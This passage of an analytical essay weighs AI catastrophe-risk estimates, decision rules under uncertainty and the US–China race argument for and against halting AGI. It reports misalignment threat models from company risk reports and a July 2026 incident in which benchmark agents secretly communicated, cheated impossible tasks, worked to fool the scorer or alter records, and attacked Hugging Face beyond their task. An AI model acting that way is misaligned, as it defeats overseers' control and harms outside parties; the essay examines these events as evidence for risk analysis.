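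| Hubinger, 2026 | extinction | about 2036 | above 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | about 2029 | "high" |

Hubinger's estimate is for a far worse outcome in a much shorter time than the LEAP experts' similar figure of 10%. A fairer comparison is with the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2050. The median AI specialist at the time gave 1.1%, and the median superforecaster gave 0.03%, less than 1/300 of Hubinger's estimate, even though the tournament's deadline was later.

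The halt argument depends on the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds AGI, and none of these figures is quite that. Most of the forecasts also cover futures in which nobody builds it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, thinks there is an even chance that anyone builds AGI this century, and thinks AI can only be catastrophic if they do. Then the forecaster's chance of catastrophe if somebody builds AGI is 10%.

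### The case for ignoring all of these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should disregard all such probabilities. They start from the two gaps described in Section 2, the lack of comparable past cases and of an accepted theory. Without either, the only remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's reputation. Perhaps a government should trust a guess about extinction from someone who has predicted elections and wars well for years.

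Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a forecaster can have an excellent record and still judge rare events terribly. One forecaster might always state the true probability, while a second does the same but never goes below 1%. If a disaster has a true chance of one in a million, the second forecaster overstates it ten-thousandfold. But if the true probabilities of the events they predict are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and the usual scoring rules give them nearly the same score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart under one standard rule, and about a trillion under another.

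Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates are probably too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. One popular scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer naming a higher figure. Politicians also don't know what to do with the numbers. Lina Khan, when she was chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say 15% is about a thousand times too high for that label.

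I think much of this is right, but the argument about track records is weaker than it looks.

The figure of a hundred million comes from mixing rare events with common ones. Testing a forecaster on rare events alone would expose bad forecasts quickly. If someone correctly gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. But it is hard to find 300 rare events that resemble losing control of a superintelligence. The argument about track records therefore depends on the lack of comparable cases and adds little to that point.

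The claim that estimates run too high is also one-sided. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that there are reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they set these aside because they think the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. Placing the burden there doesn't show that the true figure is low.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came from a reader in the comments, who pointed out that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but it is unclear how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk. Their case is stronger when they recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The same reader reasonably asks that such policies also help if the risk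 is high.

Forecasts may still be useful for other purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects, where people can find out who was right. People can also check the LEAP panel's forecast of a one-in-four chance of a major harm event by 2031, and the panel's paired scenarios show what harm the experts think faster progress would cause.

### What the companies publish instead

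Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 gives its main verdicts in words such as "low". It covers the models the company had on 15 July and describes eight ways one of them might cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions, such as by sabotaging safety research, planting hidden flaws in code, or copying itself to outside computers. For each, Anthropic argues that the misbehaviour is unlikely or that staff would probably catch it in time.

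Unlike a bare percentage, this lets readers see which claims the verdict depends on. Much of it depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without leaving traces. Because Anthropic accepts this claim, it can treat the absence of evidence of serious misbehaviour as evidence that there is none. If the claim is false, several of the report's other arguments also fail.

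According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the misalignment rating has risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report in February. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has reviewed the section of each report on AI automating research. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

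That threshold concerns whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR saw, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

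Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but it means competition between AI companies is one reason the public can't judge the risk.

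OpenAI is working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a certain kind of frontier training run, and called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It also said that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases as part of the company's process, with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before its release.

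A good safety case could do for AI what the 1946 calculation did for the atmosphere, but the companies have no well-tested laws to work from, only observations of their models. Their documents also cover particular models at a particular time, so they don't estimate the danger from AGI. So Hubinger can call today's models low-risk and still fear extinction within ten years without contradicting himself.

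### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. An agent passes by breaking into a piece of software and retrieving a hidden string of data. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

Three outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. About 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many were stuck on impossible tasks and looking for a way to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the hidden data without breaking into anything.

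The agents went further because they expected the automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They organised large joint projects to fool the scorer or alter the records. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat.

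A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the investigation's data. The rest was too much for the investigators to analyze on their own, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

A single incident is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. This one refutes the claims that agents will stay within their task unless a person tells them to leave it, and that agents will act alone if their developers mean to isolate them. It also undermines any safety calculation that treats agents' failures as independent, since hundreds of these agents failed together. The incident closely fits Christiano's worry, because the agents were trying to get a passing score by any available means.

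The July incident is much weaker evidence about the chance of catastrophe. Suppose you had put that chance at 10% before July. If such an incident is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, your estimate should rise to about 18%. If it is equally likely in both, your estimate should stay at 10%. You might lower it if you think early, visible failures push people into fixing things. How far your estimate should move, and in which direction, depends on the ratio of those two likelihoods, and there are no data to calculate it.

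Counting the harm so far doesn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend line through deaths caused by AI would describe today's technology, not the future systems that people fear. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one we get.

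### How wide is the range?

People who have thought hard about the question put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century anywhere from well under 1% to well over 50%. The median superforecaster in 2022 was near the bottom of that range, Irving's estimate of 50% is towards the top, and Yudkowsky is close to certain of a catastrophe. The evidence doesn't rule out a true figure outside this range.

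The range doesn't seem to have narrowed. In 2022 the median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and in 2026 the median LEAP expert gave between 2% and 10%, depending on how fast AI advances. These are different panels answering slightly different questions, so the lower figures are weak evidence that experts have become calmer. The LEAP questions closed a month before the Hugging Face attack. The insiders who spoke out in the autumn were more alarmed and were worried about much nearer dates.

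The usefulness of so wide a range depends on how bad extinction would be compared with how good AGI could be. Under the expected-value rule from Section 1, someone who thinks the two are equally large should favour building AGI at any risk below 50%, which covers most of the range. Someone who thinks extinction would be a thousand times larger should refuse at any risk above about 0.1%, which is below even the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%.

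## If the odds are unknown, does it follow that we should stop?

Estimates of the risk run from well under 1% to near certainty, and no one can decide what to do from them alone. A decision-maker also has to judge how good and how bad the outcomes would be, and needs a rule for acting when the odds are uncertain. We'll assume for now that one decision-maker decides for the whole world, so no rival carries on after a halt.

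### One gamble, several rules

Suppose building AGI is worth +100 if AI proves controllable and −10,000 if it doesn't, while stopping is worth 0. These numbers are invented, and all that matters is that disaster is a hundred times as bad as success is good.

If the probability of disaster is p, the expected value of building is

100 × (1 − p) − 10,000 × p = 100 − 10,100p.

This is positive only when p is below 100/10,100, or about 1%. Someone who is 98% confident that all will go well should therefore stop.

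Now suppose we know only that p lies between 0.1% and 50%. Building has an expected value of about +90 at the low end and −4,950 at the high end. Ordinary expected value needs a single p, so decision theorists have proposed other rules for cases like this.

The most cautious rule is to judge each option by its worst expected value anywhere in the range. The worst expected value is −4,950 for building and 0 for stopping, so this rule favours stopping. If p could be anything from 0 to 100%, the rule becomes maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

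A less pessimistic rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst values. With equal weights, building scores (90 − 4,950)/2 = −2,430. Building beats stopping only if the best case gets more than 98% of the weight.

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option does than the best alternative. If p is really 0.1%, stopping gives up 90. If p is really 50%, building leaves us 4,950 worse off than stopping would have, so the rule again means stopping.

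Another option is to keep using expected value and average over the possible values of p. Someone who is 95% sure that p is 0.1%, but allows a 5% chance that it is 50%, should act as if p were about 2.6%, and so should stop. A small doubt is therefore enough to make an optimist support a halt, without any special rule for unknown odds. But somebody has to choose the 95% and the 5%, and those who think the risk cannot be quantified will ask where those numbers came from.

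### How much depends on the payoffs

The rules agree here mainly because the loss from disaster is so much larger than the gain from success. They stop agreeing if success is worth more, even with disaster still at −10,000 and the same range for p.

| Value of success | Break-even p | Building at p = 0.1% | Building at p = 50% | Worst-case expected value | Equal mix | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
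| +100 | 1% | +90 | −4,950 | stop | stop | stop |
| +4,000 | 29% | +3,986 | −3,000 | stop | build | build |
| +10,000 | 50% | +9,980 | 0 | tie | build | build |

In the middle row, whether a cautious person should stop or build depends on what they fear. Someone who fears the worst case should stop, but someone who fears regret should build, because stopping might forgo 3,986 and building might lose only 3,000.

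The worst-case rule is also very sensitive to the top of the range. With the original payoffs and a range of 0.1% to 0.9%, the worst expected value of building is +9, so building is the better choice under the rule. Whether the technology is built could then depend on whether the range ends at 0.9% or 1.1%, and nobody has a good way to settle that.

Plain maximin avoids that problem by ignoring probabilities. It would still favour stopping if success were worth a million and disaster had a one-in-a-trillion chance. By the same reasoning, nobody should cross a road to see a friend, since the worst outcome of staying at home is only boredom. Supporters of a halt therefore need to explain why we should apply to AGI a rule that would be absurd in daily life.

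### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that cost-benefit analysis fails when the possible harm is ruin. Ruin is a loss that can't be undone, as when a gambler loses everything or a species goes extinct. They were writing about genetically modified crops, but human extinction through AI would clearly be ruin in their sense.

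Taleb and colleagues base part of their case on repetition. If an activity carries a probability r of ruin each year, and r never changes, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. At 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At one in ten thousand a year, it is about 99% over a century and about 37% over ten thousand years. Ruin approaches certainty as the years add up, so they would treat any genuine risk of it as if it were inevitable.

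Taleb and colleagues argue that this arithmetic applies even to what looks like a single gamble, because whoever finds one small risk of ruin reasonable will find the next one reasonable too. Companies keep training more capable models, and each could carry a new risk of ruin, so the argument fits AI fairly well even though building AGI might seem to be a one-time risk.

But the arithmetic assumes that the risk doesn't fall quickly. If the first model carries a 1% risk and each later model carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving all of them, however many are built, is about 98%. So a developer can accept the mathematics of ruin and still go ahead, but needs evidence that safety is improving fast enough.

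Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad, because the harm extends to all future time. If so, any non-zero chance of ruin carries an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. In the worked example, the break-even chance of disaster then falls from 1% to zero.

The same argument applies to stopping, which also carries some chance of extinction, for instance through a war or pandemic that AGI would have prevented. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, both options have an expected value of minus infinity, and the calculation can't rank them. Taleb and colleagues say that some risks are small enough to treat as zero, because the Earth has survived billions of years of natural variation. That reasoning covers most natural hazards, but not nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, which are too recent to have such a record.

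People also disagree about which risks count as ruin problems. Taleb and colleagues call for severe limits on genetically modified crops but are easier on nuclear energy, whose harms they consider more limited and better understood. In their crop scenario, one variety takes over the world's food supply and a disease then destroys it. The Parrott Lab, a plant-science group at the University of Georgia, objects that this scenario ignores biological constraints. If the biologists are right, the mathematics of ruin doesn't apply to the crops. Similarly, anyone making the argument about AI has to show first that it really could cause global ruin.

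### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue maximin by restricting it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he adapted a set of conditions from John Rawls. Choosing by the worst outcome is reasonable, on this view, when four things are true:

- the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities;
- they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees;
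- the other choices have outcomes they could hardly accept;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic, not merely imaginable.

This principle doesn't require us to stop building the road, because accident statistics give us the odds. It also lets people ignore a prophecy that a new tunnel will wake an angry god, because that outcome isn't realistic.

AGI seems to meet three of the conditions. This section already assumes that we lack reliable probabilities. Almost everyone finds extinction unacceptable, and it seems realistic enough, given how many AI researchers take it seriously. The condition about gains is the difficult one.

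Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge as it opens. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing you and your two closest relatives. You'd refuse, because you care so little about saving five minutes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who cares a great deal about the gain because the cautious choice guarantees only a few more months. Gardiner's conditions therefore support maximin in the taxi but not in the hospital. Anyone who uses them to justify a halt must first decide what AGI is worth, which is the kind of question maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

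### Caution, burden of proof and prohibition

The precautionary principle has weaker and stronger versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which Taleb and colleagues quote, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This only removes an excuse for inaction. The version Taleb and colleagues propose forbids an action suspected of being dangerous until science is nearly certain that it is safe, and requires the people who want to act to prove that it is.

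The legal argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* is closer to the Rio version. Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that precaution is now a general principle of international law. They combine it with the human right to life, which they think obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Together, the two would give states a duty to act against the risk of extinction by AI even though nobody knows how large that risk is.

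If the argument works, it creates a duty to regulate, which licensing or compulsory testing might satisfy. The article acknowledges that the principle's exact legal scope is still disputed. A duty to protect life may also favor continuing development if advanced AI could cure fatal diseases. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* also goes no further than a duty of caution.

On these weaker readings, precaution only moves the burden of proof to the developer. How much that matters depends on the standard of proof. In the worked example, a sensible standard would be to show that p is below 1%. But if nobody can give a well-founded estimate of p, nobody can meet that standard, and moving the burden stops the work just as a ban would. People who want to move the burden without halting AI need to name evidence that a developer could produce and explain why it would be good enough.

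Precaution also needs a way to filter out trivial risks. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes this difficulty in a different debate, about protecting AI systems that might be able to suffer. The precautionary principle has to apply only above some probability of sentience, or it would protect everything. But nobody can apply it with confidence if they can't tell whether a system exceeds that probability.

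The halt argument has the same difficulty, so it can't rest on complete ignorance. It has to claim both that p is too large to ignore and that nobody knows its value. These claims are compatible, since you can see that the ice on a pond is worth worrying about without knowing the odds of falling through. But the first is a claim about the size of the risk, and supporters of a halt have to argue for it.

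### Stopping has risks too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a more general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that the precautionary principle, taken strictly, forbids every option, including precaution, because even doing nothing carries risks. A ban on a drug, for example, protects people from its side effects but exposes them to the disease it treats. People who invoke the principle tend to notice only one set of risks.

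In the worked example, stopping was worth 0. Suppose instead that without AGI there is a probability q of another, equally bad catastrophe that controllable AI would have prevented. Stopping is then worth −10,000 × q. If q is 1%, stopping is worth −100, and the break-even risk for building rises from 1% to 2%.

But q may be unknown too. If it could also be anything from 0.1% to 50%, the worst expected value is −5,000 for stopping and −4,950 for building, so the worst-case rule now favours building. Minimax regret does too, because the maximum regret is 4,940 for building and 5,090 for stopping. Small changes in either range could reverse the verdict again, so these rules are not useful for choosing between two options whose risks cannot be quantified.

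Supporters of a halt can reply that we are not equally ignorant about the two risks. People have lived without AGI for their whole history, including eight decades with nuclear weapons. That record is biased, since nobody would be here to examine it if humanity had died out, but we have no record at all of living with a superintelligence. q covers only disasters that AGI would have prevented and that strike during the halt, so for a ten-year halt it is probably well below 50%.

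Sunstein does accept a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes that nobody can assign a probability to, as long as regulators also weigh the downsides of the precautions. So his objection is strongest against people who invoke precaution as if stopping had no downsides.

The better reply is that a halt can be reversed, unlike extinction. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty to halt dangerous AI, use this reasoning to argue for conservative limits under "fundamental uncertainty." They would rather stop too early than cross an unknown threshold. A limit that turns out to be too strict can be raised.

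Waiting can be worthwhile even for someone who expects to build. Suppose p is 5%, and a halt would reveal for certain whether AI can be controlled but reduce the payoff by 20. Building now is worth −405, and never building is worth 0. Halting, then building only if AI turns out to be controllable, is worth 95% × 100 − 20 = +75. Even at p = 0.1%, halting first is better than building at once if the halt reduces the payoff by less than 10.

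I think this is the best argument for a halt rather than a permanent ban. It doesn't rely on maximin, and it holds over the whole range of p. But it works only if people learn something during the halt. If research makes no progress, or if nobody can learn what they need without building the dangerous systems, we lose 20 by halting and are no closer to a decision.

### Cowen and Alexander

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen concludes from our ignorance that we should go ahead with AI. He says nobody foresaw what the printing press would do when it was new, and nobody can foresee what AI will do. The press brought the scientific revolution as well as the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but he thinks anyone replaying history would keep it. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, the view that every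 specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction.

Cowen also argues that destruction is easier to describe than the slow, complicated ways a society adapts. In his view, people become more pessimistic the longer they debate an unknown future, and their pessimism is weak evidence about what will happen. He nevertheless supports work on making AI safe, and has funded some of it.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to argue that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. If a hundred-mile-long alien starship were approaching Earth, people would be right to worry even though they had no idea what was about to happen.

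Past experience doesn't settle whether the risk is low, because the estimate depends on which past cases we compare AI to. Someone can point to a hundred major inventions, none of which killed everyone, and infer a risk near 0%. Alexander can point to about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species of human ancestor replaced a less intelligent one and, on his telling, wiped it out. That comparison suggests a risk near 100%. It also doesn't help to list a hundred things the aliens might want and conclude that extinction has a 1% chance, because the items on the list aren't equally likely.

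Alexander is right that radical uncertainty is no reason to treat a risk as small. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* observed that it should raise optimists' estimates of the risk and lower pessimists'. When the break-even risk is only 1%, that shift moves optimists above it and leaves most pessimists above it, which favours stopping.

Alexander's own suggestion is less convincing. He says that anyone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But ask whether AI will kill everyone, take control and leave people alive, or do neither, and the same even-handedness gives extinction one third. Assigning 50% is another way of counting scenarios, with a list of two. (Alexander doesn't rely on it himself. His estimate at the time was 33%, and he says he reached it by thinking about the question at length.)

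Cowen also has a better argument, which Alexander's reply doesn't address. Asked whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land, Cowen answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. He argues that the unusual stability of the past few decades is ending anyway, so people face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and with AI they might at least get something in return. This is a version of Sunstein's point. It shows that stopping is uncertain, but not that it is as uncertain, or as dangerous, as building a superintelligence. Even when every option is risky, people have reason to prefer the one whose safety has been better tested.

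### What would success be worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for what AI might bring. In his simpler model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Growth in the United States has been about 2% a year for the past 150 years. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. The expected loss of life from a year of AI is therefore worth 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% growth it brings, so AI is at first worth using.

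As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. They should switch AI off once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the risk then offsets the 10% gain. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra money declines. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare (economists call this log utility), people should run AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If welfare has an upper limit however rich people get, then in one standard version of the model they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total extinction risk of 4%.

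At a risk of 2% a year instead of 1%, the loss is 12% from the start, and people should never switch AI on, even with log utility. Jones says that he made up both figures and that our uncertainty surely includes both. So his model can't make up for not knowing the risk. In this case, if we don't know whether the risk is 1% or 2%, we don't know whether to run AI for 40 years or not at all.

In his richer model, extinction is a one-off risk when people adopt AI, and AI can lengthen life as well as raise incomes. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The left-hand column measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and 1.01 is very close to log utility.

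| Rate of diminishing value | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because wealth can raise welfare only up to a limit. Longer life is different because the possible gain and the possible loss are both years of life. People who would accept only a small risk for money might accept a large one for another century of life.

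In the units of the worked example, the 4.9% cut-off corresponds to a value of about +515 for success, and the 29% cut-off to about +4,100, which is close to the +4,000 at which the cautious rules began to disagree. So the answer depends a good deal on whether AGI would cure ageing and disease or mainly make people rich.

Giving more weight to the distant future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, because a whole future is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same weighting can push the acceptable risk above 90%, because future people would live longer too.

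Jones acknowledges that his model has important omissions. It treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of extinction, although many people think extinction is worse, and it leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *'The AI Dilemma'*, adds pauses. According to an August 2025 update, a coding error had distorted the results, and in the corrected version some pauses are worthwhile.

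### How long should a dying patient wait?

Nick Bostrom helped make human extinction a serious academic subject, so his 2026 paper surprised many of the people he had influenced. In it, he considers only people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and Bostrom thinks a controllable superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing.

His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, death rates would fall to those of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy if

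(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever p is below about 97%. In the worked example's units, success would be worth +340,000. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting might make AI safer, so Bostrom then asks when to launch. Each year of delay reduces the risk from AI, but people go on dying in the meantime. These are some of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, first counting every future year of life equally, then counting each year 3% less than the one before.

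| Risk if launched today | Fall in risk per year of safety work | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years |
| 50% | 0% | none | never launch |
| 95% | 1% | 14 years | 93 years |

When the risk is 50% and nobody is making progress on safety, a modest preference for the near future is enough to change the advice from launching at once to never launching. The most startling recommendations depend on valuing the thirteenth century of a person's life as much as the next hundred years. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and when he accounts for this risk aversion, the recommended delays usually get longer.

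One of Bostrom's models covers the case where the risk is unknown. The decision-maker starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, and tests the system as safety work proceeds. The best plan is then to launch if the system keeps passing and continue working if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a launch date in advance. This usually means waiting a year or two for a system that wasn't very dangerous to begin with. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists, so he favours reaching AGI quickly and pausing just before its full release. In the model, a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails 30% of its tests. But a real system that behaved well only when tested would pass, so following the plan would mean releasing it early.

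Bostrom's figures give an estimate of the lives lost to delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have prevented every one of those deaths, a year's halt has to reduce the risk of extinction by about three quarters of a percentage point to save more lives than it loses. That loss is serious but doesn't rule out a halt, and it is an upper limit, since no technology would end all death on the day of its launch. The required reduction falls to about 0.07 of a percentage point if future people count equally and ten times as many of them will live as are alive now.

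Häggström's first objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom leaves those generations out. Bostrom is open about this restriction and says that other factors matter for deciding what is best overall, but his conclusion depends mostly on the restriction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept higher risks.

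Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm beyond the delay. The system for enforcing it might become a means of oppression. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous jump when it ends. Pausing too early might leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help. These possibilities weaken the claim that a halt is easy to reverse, but nobody can put a probability on them either.

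Häggström also objects that nobody has asked humanity whether it accepts the risk. He thinks most people would be appalled at an offer of a thousand-year life at even a 1% risk of killing everyone, and that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. He has refused to offer a rival calculation because he thinks the uncertainties are too large for a mathematical model to be more than decoration. His refusal is consistent, and it means his case for stopping has to rest on consent.

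### What has to be added to "unknown"

Getting from "nobody knows the odds" to "stop" by way of a cautious decision rule takes at least four more premises.

- The chance of catastrophe is too large to ignore, even though nobody can say what it is.
- The benefits of AGI are small compared with the loss, or will still be there after a halt.
- Stopping doesn't carry unquantifiable dangers of a similar size.
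- In such cases people should give most of the weight to the worst results.

A halt that is meant to end also requires that people can learn, while it lasts, whether AI is controllable.

The premise about benefits most needs defending. If success is valued at +100, every rule in this section favours stopping unless stopping has comparable dangers of its own, but at Bostrom's +340,000, even the worst-case rule favours building across the whole range from 0.1% to 50%. People who agree that the odds are unknown can still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what AGI would be worth and whether its benefits can wait. They probably can wait for someone who is 30 and healthy, but someone who is 80 and ill has much more to lose from a long halt.

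The argument from consent doesn't require knowing the odds. If nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of death without their agreement, a company has no right to build AGI, however large the benefits. Many people believe something like this about medical experiments. But governments routinely impose small risks on people who haven't agreed to them, by approving roads and power stations, so the principle needs a limit on how much risk is too much. And a majority vote wouldn't amount to consent from the minority, some of whom would die of diseases that AI might have cured during a halt.

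## If one country stops and its rival does not, is the world safer?

Section 4 assumed that one decision-maker could stop AGI everywhere. In practice, the United States can stop only its own developers, and the effect on everyone else depends on what China does. People who object that China would build AGI instead think the result would be worse.

### Who gives the reply, and why

Three witnesses told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2023 that China would keep building advanced AI if the United States stopped. They spoke about a month after an open letter asked for a six-month pause. Jason Matheny, the president of the research organisation RAND, thought a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to arrange, Fox News reported, and said it wasn't clear how the United States would benefit from one. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the company Shift5, expected adversaries to keep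 developing AI while Americans gave up their leadership on ethics. Shyam Sankar, of the defence software company Palantir, pointed out that Beijing already required generative AI to display socialist characteristics, and feared that such constraints could become the world's standard.

These witnesses worried mainly about whose values AI would reflect. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, makes a much stronger case. It argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove that limit. Armed forces could also start using a new AI capability in weeks rather than years. Anthropic's example is its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built it first, the Chinese government could have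 used it to break into critical American infrastructure.

Anthropic also thinks that a close race would make both sides less careful, because companies would test models less before releasing them and governments would be reluctant to regulate. It wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls on chips and stopping Chinese laboratories from copying American models. The essay argues for that lead, not against a halt, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back its competitors. But its reasons are the best available to anyone who replies that China would build advanced AI instead.

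American officials put it more bluntly in September 2026, as the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, predicted that "China will overlap us" if the government starts to regulate AI (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium, saying the country would "lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

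Both men also said that AI companies were free to slow down. Bessent said in an interview that the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to" (quoted in Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). This is hard to reconcile with the argument that China would build advanced AI instead. If every leading American company chose to stop, China would gain as much ground as if Congress had ordered them to.

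### Carelessness and dominance

The reply that China would build advanced AI instead combines two fears. The first is that a careless rival loses control of AGI and causes a catastrophe for everyone. In support, Anthropic cites the finding that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. The second is that the rival keeps control and uses AGI to dominate. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana said in March 2026 that if the Chinese win "they'll seize the moment and dominate us" (Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Exclusive* (2026)).

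A person can consistently fear both that a careless rival will lose control of its AGI and that the rival will keep control and use it to dominate others, because these are different outcomes. If the AGI has a 20% chance of escaping control, the first fear applies to that 20% and the second to the other 80%. The less likely someone thinks loss of control is, the more their case against a halt has to rest on the fear of dominance.

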